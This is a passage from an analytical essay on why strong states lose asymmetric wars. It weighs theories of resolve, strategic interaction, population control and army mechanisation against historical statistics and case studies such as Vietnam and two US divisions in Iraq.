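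Vietnam may also be a poor guide to the usual result. Rosen (1972) studied 40 international wars in *War power and the willingness to suffer*. Mueller reports that, in this study, a side that was stronger but less willing to suffer had about a 60 percent chance of winning. If resolve generally outweighed power, that figure would be below 50 percent. But it is well under the nearly 80 percent that Beckley found for the side with more net resources, although the two studies used different wars and measures. Rosen's sample is small, and only some of the 40 wars can have been between a stronger side and one more willing to suffer, so the figure could easily have been somewhat higher or lower. It suggests that superior resolve reduces a stronger opponent's advantage but does not usually cancel it.

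### Measuring resolve before the result is known

To predict a war's winner from resolve, someone has to measure resolve beforehand rather than infer it from the outcome. Public statements are little help because, as Mueller remarks, a leader is unlikely to announce that he will quit if he has not won in six months. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson promised to stay in Vietnam whatever the risk and cost. In 1966 the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh promised to fight for twenty years if the Americans wanted to. The promises sounded similar, but only Ho's proved reliable.

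Casualty figures record losses a side has already endured, so they come too late to forecast a war's outcome. They also don't show how many more losses a side that won quickly would have accepted.

Mack can answer this, because he infers resolve from the power gap, which an observer can measure before the war. Arreguín-Toft objects that the power gap is a poor guide to resolve, because strong states often treat distant wars as vital. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that the empire depended on India, that India depended on the sea route around the Cape, and that the Cape was unsafe unless Britain controlled two small Boer republics inland. American leaders reasoned similarly about Vietnam. Even the journalist David Halberstam, later one of the war's best-known critics, wrote in 1965 that Vietnam was perhaps one of only five or six countries truly vital to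 American interests.

Mack anticipated part of this objection. Governments at war always claim that vital interests are at stake, but according to Mack, the beliefs and political strength of the war's opponents are what count in the long run. This is a fair description of the United States after 1968, but it makes the theory much less useful for prediction, since nobody can work out the future strength of an antiwar movement from population and troop numbers.

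Britain won the South African War at great expense, as one would expect of a strong state that thought its empire was at risk. The objection therefore does more to weaken the claim that stronger states have less resolve than the claim that greater resolve leads to victory.

Mack's explanations of exceptions raise a similar difficulty. Neither Hungary in 1956 nor Czechoslovakia in 1968 could have invaded the Soviet Union, yet Soviet forces crushed both. Mack argues that local resistance collapsed quickly and that Moscow feared for its belt of buffer states. Portugal held on to its African colonies long after richer empires had left, which Mack attributes to settlers, oil and an economy too weak to profit from Africa without ruling it. Each explanation is plausible, but if a scholar can always find a special interest when a strong side fights on, no case can count against the theory. Mack accepts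 some of this and presents the argument as a guide to what researchers should look for, rather than a model to apply mechanically.

Mack did make two forecasts in 1974, shortly after army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship. Mack wrote that Portugal would withdraw from Africa and Britain from Northern Ireland, and that only the timing and manner were undecided. Portugal had left its African colonies by the end of 1975. Britain stayed in Northern Ireland, and the 1998 peace agreement keeps the province in the United Kingdom for as long as a majority there wants it. The correct forecast, about Portugal, was easier to make because the new Portuguese leader had already said that the colonial wars could not be won.

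### Why the strong side's record got worse

Arreguín-Toft's second objection is that the theory does not explain why some asymmetric wars end quickly while others last for years. Public patience can run out only if the war is long. Mack admits that he assumes the insurgents survive and asks only how they then win. In the model, he explains the first limit, the strong side's patience, but leaves out the third, the time needed to destroy the weak side.

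The third objection is that this view does not explain the long decline in the strong side's share of victories. Every war on Arreguín-Toft's list meets the same threshold for the power gap, so if a large gap weakens the strong side's resolve, it should have done so in 1840 as well as in 1960.

A defender of Mack can reply that most colonial conquests ended before opposition at home had time to form. The two early exceptions Mack names, the South African War and the Irish rebellion of 1916–22, were long and bitter, and both caused serious opposition in Britain. But this reply explains the trend only if wars became longer, and something other than the power gap must have lengthened them. Arreguín-Toft accepts that delay wears down a strong side's political support, and looks for the cause of the delay in the two sides' strategies.

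Another possible reply is that international conditions changed. The United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid, its programme for rebuilding postwar Europe, unless the Dutch settled with Indonesia's nationalists. Mack calls this threat the critical factor in that war and says that such pressures depend on the historical period. Changes in these pressures could explain part of the trend. But Mack's account of Indonesia contradicts his closing claim that internal dissent was behind every forced withdrawal, because the decisive pressure there came from an ally.

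### Whether democracies are more likely to lose

If strong states lose because their publics lose patience, democracies should be especially vulnerable. Gil Merom argues this in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), using France in Algeria as a main example. In his account, winning a small war requires either accepting heavy casualties or using great brutality to reduce them, and an influential part of a democratic public will tolerate neither.

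Mack had considered the idea in 1975 and accepted only part of it. Censorship helps a government at war. The American bombing of Laos caused far less controversy than the war in Vietnam because the press could not get near it. But Mack argued that the divisions come from the type of war, and that in a closed political system they appear within the ruling elite. Portuguese officers overthrew their country's dictatorship while it was fighting three wars in Africa, and the Soviet Union, whose leaders did not face free elections, left Afghanistan in 1989.

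The statistics do not support the idea that democracies are especially weak at fighting insurgencies. Zhukov's draft paper *Evaluating Success in Counterinsurgency, 1804-2000* (2007) compared 191 insurgencies using two definitions of success. The lenient definition required the government to disrupt the rebels' ability to keep operating, with no revival within two years. The strict definition also required it to keep the region largely peaceful and under its authority for at least five years.

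| Type of government | Insurgencies | Lenient success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 67 | 78% | 25% |
| Autocracy | 68 | 38% | 15% |
| Mixed | 56 | 52% | 9% |

Democracies did best under both the lenient and the strict definition of success. They also tend to be richer, so Zhukov compared governments while holding wealth, terrain, period and other factors constant. Under the lenient definition, the odds of success were still about four times as high for democracies as for autocracies. Under the strict definition, the democratic advantage disappeared, and wealth, industry and military spending mattered more. The exact figures are uncertain because only 32 campaigns met the strict definition and many codings rest on Zhukov's own reading of the histories. Still, they give no sign that democracies do worse than autocracies.

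This does not quite test Merom's argument, which concerns democracies fighting abroad, because Zhukov's list includes many governments fighting rebels at home. A closer test is Zhukov's finding that democracies lost their advantage when they aided an undemocratic government, as the United States did in South Vietnam. Zhukov found only four successes of this kind, all of them British.

Zhukov's comparison of wars at home and abroad supports Mack's argument more than Merom's. Governments of all types achieved strict success in 7 percent of campaigns in foreign countries or colonies, against 17 percent of campaigns overall. Campaigns abroad lasted 6.3 years on average, compared with 10 years for domestic ones. Distance itself made no clear difference. Britain defeated the Maori almost 19,000 kilometres from home, while Vietnam failed against the Khmer Rouge in neighbouring Cambodia. The lower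 success rate and shorter campaigns abroad are roughly what one would expect if states give up sooner when the country at stake is not their own. But foreign armies also tend to know less about the people the rebels live among, and Zhukov's figures cannot separate that handicap from a lack of resolve.

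## The view that the match of strategies decides

Arreguín-Toft argues that the length of an asymmetric war, which Mack left unexplained, depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A weak side that stands and fights usually loses before opposition to the war can form in the stronger country, while one that avoids battle gives that opposition time to grow.

### The four pairings

Arreguín-Toft defines a strategy as a plan for using armed forces to reach a military or political goal, and he sorts strategies by their target. A direct strategy targets the opponent's capacity to fight, mainly its army, while an indirect strategy targets its will. The strong side can use a direct strategy by advancing to destroy the enemy's forces or capture its capital. Its indirect option is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly through violence against civilians.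 The weak side can use a direct strategy by trying to stop the attacking army, or an indirect one by waging guerrilla war.

The scheme treats the strong side as the attacker, although weak sides started eleven of the 197 wars on his list.

| Strong side's strategy | Weak side's strategy | Expected winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong side, quickly | The armies meet in battle and nothing shields the smaller one |
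| Direct attack | Guerrilla war | Weak side | Guerrillas avoid battle, and the civilians whom the attacker kills bring them recruits |
| Bombing or blockade of civilians | Direct defence | Weak side | The pressure works slowly and tends to stiffen resistance |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla war | Strong side | The attacker destroys the refuges and civilian support that guerrillas need |

Arreguín-Toft expects the strong side to win when both strategies are direct or both are indirect, which he calls a same-approach interaction. He expects the weak side to win when one strategy is direct and the other indirect, which he calls an opposite-approach interaction.

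He illustrates barbarism against guerrillas with Russia's war of 1830–59 against the Murids, Muslim tribes of the Caucasus. Chechen fighters ambushed Russian columns and vanished into the beech forests. The Russians eventually felled so many trees that they could bring up heavy guns and shell the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed.

The example also shows a weakness in the categories. Clearing the forest reduced the Murids' capacity to fight at least as much as their will. Arreguín-Toft writes that barbarism works against guerrillas by destroying their capacity to fight, yet he classes it as indirect. The labels "same" and "opposite" therefore explain little on their own. A simpler reading of the table is that the strong side wins when it can reach what the weak side needs to keep fighting, such as an army or a forest.

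### Why delay favours the weak

A country with a very large advantage expects to win quickly. When it doesn't, its leaders can escalate, which raises the cost of the war, or carry on as before and look incompetent. Either choice adds to the pressure at home to end the war. Leaders who want to avoid calling up reserves or raising taxes may also turn to brutality, which saves their own soldiers but risks a scandal at home and intervention from abroad.

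Arreguín-Toft keeps Mack's idea that strong states are politically vulnerable, but limits it to wars that last longer than expected. In the earlier model of patience and losses, guerrilla warfare makes the strong side take longer to destroy its opponent. His version also makes patience depend on expectations. A public might tolerate five years of fighting if it had prepared for ten, but might not if it had expected to win in months. He therefore advises strong states to prepare their people for long wars, even against very weak opponents.

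### The statistical test

To test the theory, Arreguín-Toft read the history of each war and coded both sides' strategies. In 134 of 173 wars, the pairing of strategies stayed the same throughout. In 29 it changed, and he used the final pairing. In the other ten, different pairings occurred at the same time, and he judged which one was decisive on balance.

| | Same approach | Opposite approach |
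|---|---|---|
| Won by the strong side | 76% | 37% |
| Won by the weak side | 24% | 63% |
| Average length | 2.69 years | 4.86 years |

The 63 percent figure rests on few cases. The published list contains 147 same-approach wars and only 22 opposite-approach wars with a known outcome, and weak sides won 14 of the 22. Weak sides won 29 percent of all these wars, so they would have won about six of the 22 if strategy and outcome were unrelated. A chi-squared test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if there were no relationship, gave a value of 14.56. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

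Knowing the strategies still adds little to a forecast. Someone who always picked the strong side would correctly predict 120 of the 169 wars, or 71 percent. Picking the weak side in every opposite-approach war instead would raise that to 126, or 75 percent. The gain is small because opposite-approach wars are rare.

The wars' lengths differ in the direction the theory predicts, and delay makes a strong side's defeat more likely. But strong sides won some very long same-approach wars, including the Murid War, which lasted 29 years, and France's war in Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, which lasted 12.

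Foreign help could explain this pattern instead, if weak sides with generous backers are the ones that can keep a guerrilla war going. Arreguín-Toft therefore looked separately at weak sides that received no outside support. They were still three times as likely to win opposite-approach wars as same-approach ones (chi-squared = 11.38).

Foreign help matters too. Lyall and Wilson found that states were much less likely to defeat insurgents who had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighbouring country. Jeffrey Record, whose book Small Wars Journal reviewed, considers outside assistance the factor that earlier writers had neglected. Official aid is only part of this help. Souva (2007), in *Arreguín-Toft, Ivan. How the Weak Win Wars*, a review of the 2005 book, points out that weak sides could buy modern weapons without a friendly government. In the age of empire, British, French, German and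 Austrian arms makers sold even to countries that their own governments were on bad terms with.

The results barely changed in the book, which extends the list of wars to 2003. According to Souva, the strong side won about 77 percent of the same-approach wars in that list and 37 percent of the opposite-approach ones. This is not an independent check, because the same scholar coded the wars and added only a few new ones.

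### Four contests in Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft chose Vietnam as a hard test of his theory because it is the war that best fits Mack's. He divided the American war of 1965–73 into four contests, which largely overlapped.

Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam, ran from March 1965 until a week before the November 1968 presidential election. Its main purpose was to make the North unwilling to support the guerrillas in the South. The North defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and anti-aircraft missiles. McNamara's reports eventually put the military value of the destroyed targets at zero. The raids also revived nationalist feeling, and many people who may have disliked communist rule joined the resistance. Arreguín-Toft classes the bombing as barbarism because the United States went on accepting civilian deaths after learning that the raids had no military value.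 He counts it as an American defeat that lengthened the war.

On the ground, American troops fought pitched battles against the North Vietnamese army and the larger units of the Vietcong, the communist-led rebels in the South. Both sides used direct strategies, and the Americans usually won. North Vietnamese leaders studied these battles and concluded that American mobility and firepower would destroy their big units in almost any encounter. In response, they had their troops get so close to the Americans that artillery and aircraft were of little use. They also moved more resources into the guerrilla war.

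The US Army at first fought the guerrillas directly as well. On search-and-destroy missions, its troops looked for concentrations of enemy fighters and attacked them with the help of artillery and air strikes. The shells and bombs also killed many villagers and alienated potential allies. In the mountainous far north of South Vietnam, the Marines instead formed combined action platoons of marines and local villagers. Each platoon secured one village and patrolled outwards until its area met the next platoon's. This worked militarily, but it was slow, and it drew attention to the South Vietnamese government's failure to protect its own people. Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States lost this contest.

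The fourth contest set indirect methods against the guerrillas. Under the Strategic Hamlets programme, officials forced villagers into fortified settlements and then often embezzled the money and supplies intended for them. Many villagers became active supporters of the Vietcong. The Phoenix programme, which identified and killed Vietcong leaders, did the guerrillas far more damage. Nguyen Co Thach, later Vietnam's foreign minister, admitted that it had wiped out many communist bases in the South. Arreguín-Toft counts this contest as an American victory and suggests that Phoenix may even have provoked the Tet Offensive of early 1968, in which the communists came into the open and suffered heavy losses.

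The dates do not fit this suggestion well. Phoenix began only in the second half of 1967, when the North was already planning the offensive. The Strategic Hamlets programme ran mainly in 1962 and 1963, before American combat troops arrived.

Each side thus won two contests, but the two American defeats made the war last longer than the public had been led to expect. The North could also adapt faster, because it had one force that could fight open battles and another that could fight as guerrillas. No single strategy was right against both. The historians Whittingham and Mitchell, whose work HistoryNet reviewed, argue that the American commander, William Westmoreland, could not ignore the enemy's big units to concentrate on the guerrillas. In their view, the United States lost despite putting more effort into counterinsurgency than people often realise.

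Vietnam supports a modest version of the theory. The pairings of strategies help explain why the war was long, but not why the North could outlast the United States after suffering far heavier losses. Arreguín-Toft attributes that endurance to nationalism and anger at the bombing, both sources of resolve. But he disagrees with Mack about American motives, arguing that the United States limited its effort because it feared that China would intervene and start a third world war, not because it cared little about the outcome.

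### How much of the historical trend it explains

Arreguín-Toft also uses the theory to explain why strong sides have lost more often over time. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union built armies for fast armoured warfare. Rebels in Algeria, Malaya, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. Wars between these armies and such rebels were opposite-approach wars. The share of asymmetric wars that were of this kind rose from 5.9 percent in 1800–49 to 22.2 percent in 1950–98.

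He shows that this share rose along with the strong side's failures, but he does not calculate how many of the failures it can account for. His published win rates make the calculation simple:

expected weak-side victories = (opposite-approach share × 63%) + (same-approach share × 24%)

For 1800–49 this gives 0.059 × 63 + 0.941 × 24, or about 26 percent. For 1950–98 it gives 0.222 × 63 + 0.778 × 24, or about 33 percent. In the table, the expected figures come from this formula and the last column from counting the wars on his 2001 list, and he reports neither set of figures himself.

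| Period | Opposite-approach share | Expected weak-side victories | Recorded weak-side victories | Weak-side victories in same-approach wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 5.9% | 26% | 11.8% | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| 1850–99 | 10.1% | 28% | 20.5% | 11 of 62 (18%) |
| 1900–49 | 16.1% | 30% | 34.9% | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| From 1950 | 22.2% | 33% | 51.2% | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Based on the change in strategies, weak sides' share of wins should have risen by six or seven percentage points, but the recorded rise is 39 points. Strategy therefore accounts for about a sixth of the trend. Even if weak sides had won every war in which the two sides used opposite approaches, their expected share would have risen only from 28 to 41 percent.

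Most of the change took place in same-approach wars, which the theory expects strong sides to win. Weak sides won 14 percent of these before 1900 and 40 percent afterwards. Some of the later victories, such as Japan's over Russia in 1905, also went to smaller but better armies that count as weak. Others came in colonial wars, in which politics may have changed more than strategy, as MacDonald argues. The spread of nationalism may also help explain the change. Lyall and Wilson found that foreign occupiers did worse than other governments against insurgents after the First World War, but not before it.

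The pairing of strategies still seems to matter within each period. If the weak sides in the 22 opposite-approach wars had won only as often as weak sides in same-approach wars of the same half-century, they would have won six or seven wars instead of 14. So the theory explains why wars of the same period turned out differently better than it explains why the twentieth century differed from the nineteenth.

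### Coding strategies after the result is known

Arreguín-Toft knew who had won each war when he coded its strategies. Lyall and Wilson object that strategies change during a war, which makes them hard to reduce to a single type, and that, unlike the number of vehicles in an army, they cannot be measured before the war.

Two of the coding rules make the problem worse. A bombing campaign counts as barbarism if the attacker goes on accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments have cast serious doubt on the campaign. A campaign that succeeded at once would never meet that condition, so the category partly selects for failure. Coding each war by its final pairing of strategies also links strategy to result. In the South African War, Britain fought the Boers' guerrillas for some time before it turned to concentration camps and won, so the war counts as a same-approach victory. Had Britain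 given up earlier, the war might have counted as an opposite-approach defeat, so the code partly reflects how long Britain was willing to keep trying.

Arreguín-Toft also analysed each phase of a war separately, which avoids the problem with final pairings. The gap became larger, with weak sides winning 23.1 percent of same-approach phases and 78.4 percent of opposite-approach ones. But he still knew how each phase had ended, which could have influenced how he classified the approaches.

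Some of the codings also go against his theory. The list classes the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach wars, which the theory predicts the strong side will win. If he had been fitting the codes to the outcomes, he would surely have changed these four first. The article is inconsistent about Vietnam, which a note on the method classes as an opposite-approach war. Рecoding it that way would slightly strengthen the statistical result. But if the list is right about the other three, the theory fails to predict some of the best-known defeats of strong sides.

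### Other causes and unlike wars

Souva notes that geography, technology, the type of government and the character of the leader probably all influence which strategy an army chooses, and an observer can assess many of these before a war. These factors might also affect the outcome directly. Lyall and Wilson add that a simple table of strategies and outcomes cannot hold such factors constant, or even distinguish a power ratio of five to one from one of fifty to one. The strong side's aims may matter as well, and Patricia Sullivan has tested their effect against that of strategy.

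If one of these factors works by making a certain strategy possible, strategy is still part of the explanation. Mountains, for example, might help a weak side by letting it fight as guerrillas. But a forecaster could then predict the result from a map before either side chose a strategy. Mountains may not be a good guide, though, since Lyall and Wilson found no sign that insurgents in rough country were more likely to win.

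They also object that the list mixes conventional wars, urban revolts and guerrilla wars, which may have different causes of victory. The Gulf War of 1990–91 and the Malayan Emergency of 1948–57 both count as same-approach victories for the strong side, though the first was a short war of tanks and aircraft in open desert and the second a nine-year campaign against guerrillas in the jungle. Arreguín-Toft himself says that conciliation, which includes amnesties, bribes and political reforms, affected the outcome in Malaya and seven other wars, but none of the four pairings covers it. Souva complains that the published totals do not show how often guerrilla warfare or barbarism failed.

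Including different kinds of war is useful, however. A list of only guerrilla wars contains no weak sides that chose to fight in the open, so it cannot show whether choosing guerrilla warfare improves a weak side's chances.

### Why armies keep using the wrong strategy

Arreguín-Toft argues that a strong side losing to guerrillas cannot quickly change its strategy, even though it has more resources for doing so than its opponent, because armies train and buy equipment for one kind of war. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as the main threat and prepared to fight in Europe. That was a sensible priority, but it left them with the wrong forces for Vietnam and Afghanistan.

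This explains why an army might lose one such war, but not why armies failed to reorganise after decades of similar defeats. Lyall and Wilson doubt that military bureaucracy is the main reason, because armies became more mechanised in countries with very different institutions. Fear of invasion does not explain the trend well either, since mechanisation sped up after 1945, when conquest became rare. They point instead to the commitments of industrial economies and to a shared belief about what a modern army should look like. Some of the most heavily mechanised forces belonged to poor countries such as Angola and Yemen, even though the main threat to such states often came from rebels at home.

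Weak sides also stay with losing strategies, which Souva finds puzzling because they should be less attached to their usual methods. One likely reason they avoid guerrilla warfare is what a side must sacrifice to wage it. After its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France considered waging a guerrilla war against the Prussians. It had suitable refuges and popular support, but it surrendered when it faced losing Paris.

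Strong sides sometimes change strategy during a war. Enterline, Stull and Magagnoli (2013), in *Reversal of Fortune*, studied 66 twentieth-century campaigns in which a foreign power defended a government or colonial administration against insurgents. Changing to a "hearts and minds" strategy, which, unlike barbarism, tries to win the population's support, improved the foreign power's chances only modestly, and the improvement took nearly a decade to appear. Changes made after about eight years of war did not help. To benefit, a foreign power would therefore have to change its strategy early, when it might still believe the original one was working.

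## The view that controlling the population decides

Hearts-and-minds campaigns work slowly, probably because of what it takes to hold a country. An army can defeat another army in weeks, but to hold the country afterwards it needs the inhabitants' help to collect taxes, keep order and find the people who are still fighting. American forces took Baghdad in April 2003, three weeks after invading Iraq, and American soldiers were still dying in attacks there eight years later. Some scholars conclude that the side that controls the population wins, meaning the side that can protect people who help it and punish those who help its enemy.

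### The identification problem

Insurgents wear no uniform and live among civilians who look like them. Stathis Kalyvas, in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), calls the difficulty of telling them apart the identification problem. An army that solves this problem can arrest insurgents and leave everyone else alone, so people who stay out of the insurgency are safe. Otherwise, it punishes people more or less at random. Villagers who stay out are then in as much danger as those who join, and joining at least gets them some protection.

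Neighbours usually know who the insurgents are, but informing is dangerous if the insurgents can come back at night. Kalyvas argues that people therefore inform mainly where one side is strong enough to protect them. Where the two sides are evenly matched, he argues, few dare to inform on either. A side that controls an area gets information that helps it extend its control. A government that has lost a district has trouble starting this process, however many soldiers it has in a base nearby.

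Informers also use armies to settle private quarrels, so an army that acts on tips it cannot check will arrest some people only because an informer had a land dispute with them.

In the earlier model of patience and losses, the identification problem lengthens the time the stronger side needs to destroy its opponent. More firepower shortens that time only if the stronger side knows where to aim.

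### Troops and local officials

*Occupational Hazards* (Edelstein 2004) opens with a dispute over how many soldiers an occupation needs. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld replied that it was not logical for an occupation to need as many troops as the war.

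A common rule of thumb, which James Quinlivan of RAND proposed in the 1990s, is 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. Iraq had about 25 million people, so the rule gives 500,000. The United States had about 150,000 troops there in 2003, or 6 per 1,000.

But the United States occupied Japan in 1945 with almost the same ratio, about 6 troops per 1,000 people. It began with 450,000 troops among some 72 million people and met hardly any resistance in nearly seven years. The difference was largely that Japan's own government helped the occupiers. The emperor had told his people to accept the surrender, and the ministries, police and town halls went on working under American direction. In Iraq, the occupation authority dissolved the army and dismissed senior members of the ruling Baath Party in May 2003. It lost many of the officials who knew how the country worked and gave large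 numbers of trained soldiers a grievance.

Empires had long depended on local staff. Britain could govern some 300 million Indians with an elite civil service of only about a thousand people because so many Indians served as its clerks, police and soldiers. This kind of rule is cheap, but it lasts only as long as the local staff expect the ruler to stay.

### When occupations succeed and when conquest pays

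Edelstein examined 24 completed occupations since 1815. He defines occupation as temporary control by a state that claims no permanent right to the territory, which excludes colonies and annexations. An occupation succeeded if it secured the occupier's interests in the long run and those interests justified the occupier's spending and losses. By this standard, seven succeeded, four had mixed results and thirteen failed. Six of the successes came at the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, and the other was the allied occupation of France after the Napoleonic Wars.

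An occupier needs years to build a stable order, but the longer it stays, the more the population resents it and the less its own public wants to pay. Time alone is not enough, either. The United States occupied Haiti for 19 years, from 1915 to 1934, and left with conditions there getting worse. Edelstein argues that occupiers get the time they need, and can use it, when three conditions hold:

- The population believes it needs help, usually because war has wrecked the country.
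- The occupier and the population fear the same enemy.
- The population believes that the occupier will leave and hand power to an independent local government.

Occupations succeeded in five of the seven cases where the population recognised a need for help, and failed in eleven of the thirteen where it did not. The United States occupied both Japan and southern Korea in 1945. Japan was in ruins, but Korea had suffered little war damage, had just escaped decades of Japanese rule and wanted independence at once. The Americans largely failed to win Koreans' support. A shared enemy helped in Germany. John McCloy, who headed the American occupation there from 1949, recalled that Americans could "do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet army was close, but met more criticism elsewhere.

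The favourable conditions mostly occurred together in the same few years, so the 24 cases cannot show which mattered most. Edelstein also says the numbers are too small for a significance test. But superior power clearly does not explain the pattern, since the United States was much stronger relative to Haiti than to Japan.

Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can extract a great deal from an industrial society. The writer Norman Angell had argued before the First World War that a conqueror could gain little from a modern economy, since its wealth depends on credit, trade and willing workers. Liberman's cases included Nazi rule in western Europe, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Industrial societies produce far more than their people need to survive, their factories, railways and telephone lines are easier to police than scattered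 farms, and most people with a job and a family to lose comply.

Edelstein and Liberman disagree less than it seems. Germany wanted coal, trains and money from France, and could get them by threats while French police and civil servants kept the country running. The occupiers Edelstein studied wanted a government that would stay friendly after they left, which threats alone rarely produce. He leaves out wartime occupations such as Germany's. Liberman's best cases are rich, urban societies, whereas many modern insurgencies take place in poor, rural ones, where there is less to take and much more ground to watch.

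### Why mechanised armies may learn less

States won about 80 percent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War, but well under half afterwards. Lyall and Wilson use the identification problem to explain this decline, which they trace to the way armies supply themselves.

Until the First World War, armies got most of their food and fodder near the fighting, by buying, requisitioning or looting it. Soldiers had to deal with villagers constantly, so they learned who held power locally, who hated whom, and often the language. These armies were often brutal, but they knew enough to choose their victims and to recruit local allies.

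A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home because villages can't supply them. More of its soldiers drive, repair and guard vehicles, which leaves fewer to walk through villages. It lives on large bases and covers a lot of ground without getting to know the area. Lyall and Wilson call the result information starvation. Without enough information, the army punishes the wrong people, which helps the insurgents recruit, and it is slow to discover that its approach is failing.

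There are signs of this even before 1917. On a scale where a loss scores 0 and a win 2, states whose armies lived off the land averaged 1.68, and those that also used railways averaged 1.41. Only 22 wars involved railways, though, and a gap of that size could be due to chance.

For the period after 1917, Lyall and Wilson counted soldiers per armoured vehicle in each state's army the year before the war. They sorted 167 cases into four equal groups, from more than 833 soldiers per vehicle to fewer than 109. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

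| Difference between two otherwise similar wars, 1918–2005 | Estimated fall in the state's chance of winning | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| The army is in the most mechanised group, not the least | 50% | 7–89% |
| The insurgents have both foreign aid and a refuge abroad, not neither | 87% | 52–119% |
| The state is a foreign occupier | 59% | 27–86% |

A 50 percent fall would turn a 40 percent chance into a 20 percent chance. A chance cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the range that reaches 119 percent shows how rough these estimates are.

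Mechanisation also does little to identify the winner of a particular war. Lyall and Wilson report fit on a scale from 0, where a model does no better than the average win rate, to 1, where it is perfect. The fit is 0.02 with mechanisation alone and 0.11 with all the factors together. They also found that material power, as measured by the standard index, was associated with state victory before 1918 but had no clear relationship with it afterwards.

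Lyall and Wilson found that more mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones in the same decade, which suggests that the pattern doesn't merely reflect something else that hurt states as mechanisation rose. The result also held when they allowed for regional differences and for newly independent states.

Their evidence from helicopters is weaker. States that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. But unlike the vehicle count, the helicopter count comes from the war itself, and governments may send more helicopters to wars that are going badly.

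### Two American divisions in Iraq

To test whether mechanised units learn less, Lyall and Wilson compared two US Army divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003–04. The 4th Infantry Division was the most mechanised unit in the army, while the 101st Air Assault Division had few vehicles, most of them unarmoured.

| | 101st | 4th Infantry |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
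| Inhabitants of its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200–250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The 101st received no tips from residents in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January, and used them to raid particular houses. The 4th Infantry drove armoured columns through towns to impress residents, and it arrested nearly 10,000 people. The Army's inspector general concluded that it was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. The 101st suffered about five attacks a day, compared with an average of about 25 for American divisions in Iraq. The 4th Infantry had the highest known rate.

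The number of troops does not explain the difference. The 101st had about 20,000 soldiers, or 3 for every 1,000 inhabitants. The 4th Infantry had 17,000, or 5 per 1,000, and twice that counting attached units.

However, the 4th Infantry had the more difficult area. It included Tikrit, the home region of Saddam Hussein and many of his generals, where any occupier could expect more resistance. Wilson had served as the 101st's chief of plans, and much of the evidence comes from that division's own records and a survey of 25 officers. Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive. The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th Infantry's 96, which is hard to reconcile with their use of helicopters elsewhere as a sign of mechanisation.

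The city of Sharqat provides a better-controlled comparison, because the river running through it was the boundary between the two divisions. Soldiers of the 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry visited the western half only occasionally, in vehicles. As lawlessness grew in the west, the mayor asked the Americans to put the whole city under the 101st, but the occupation authority refused.

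The 101st succeeded, but it lost two and a half times as many soldiers as its neighbour, because men on foot are easier to kill. If Mack is right that a strong side loses when casualties cause political conflict at home, the method that finds insurgents also reduces the patience at home needed to defeat them. The gains did not last. Officers noticed that residents stopped talking to them as the end of their tour approached. In November 2004, some nine months after a much smaller force replaced the division, insurgents overran police stations across Mosul, the largest city in the area.

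### The other advantages of nineteenth-century empires

MacDonald's argument that colonial rulers fought in a more favourable political context implies that nineteenth-century states would win more often whether or not their armies were mechanised. Several differences between the periods fit this argument. Colonial rulers could recruit local allies in large numbers, as Britain did with Sikh and Gurkha troops against the Indian rebellion of 1857. Few of their opponents saw themselves as one nation or had a foreign government willing to arm them. By the 1950s, Algerian rebels had bases in newly independent Tunisia and Morocco and supporters at the United Nations.

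Lyall and Wilson's comparison within decades answers only part of this. It shows that more mechanised armies did worse than less mechanised ones at the same time, but it cannot show how much of the fall between the two centuries came from mechanisation, because no army was mechanised in the nineteenth century. Their test across the two periods only separates wars before and after 1917, so it also captures everything else that changed.

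Two of their own results support MacDonald's view. Foreign occupation became a handicap only after the First World War, which fits the spread of nationalism. Foreign aid to the insurgents also has a larger estimated effect than mechanisation, which should not be the case if the main change was in what armies knew about civilians. Politics probably explains more of the difference between the centuries than mechanisation does, though mechanisation probably explains some of the differences among modern armies.

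### What victorious governments had in common

RAND's *Paths to Victory* (2013) compares 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010. It sets aside twelve, mostly wars against colonial rule or apartheid that RAND thought the governments were bound to lose, including those in Algeria and French Indochina. Governments won 28 of the remaining 59.

Every winning government did three things, and no losing government did all three. The winners cut the insurgents' tangible support, meaning their recruits, weapons, money, intelligence and refuges. They were committed to winning, rather than using the war to enrich their officials or keep foreign aid coming. Their forces adapted when the insurgents changed methods.

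RAND found that tangible support matters more than popularity. In 14 cases the government cut the insurgents' supplies while the insurgents kept their popular support, and the government won 12 of them. In three cases the government had the support of most of the population but did not cut the supplies, and it lost all three. This is evidence against the idea that such wars are contests for popular support, and it fits better with Kalyvas's expectation that people will cooperate with whoever controls their village, whatever they feel.

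Winning over the population still seems to help. Governments that paid serious attention to people's reasons for rebelling won 73 percent of the time, while those that focused on destroying the insurgents won 32 percent. The exact percentages are doubtful, because together they imply 25 government victories instead of 28.

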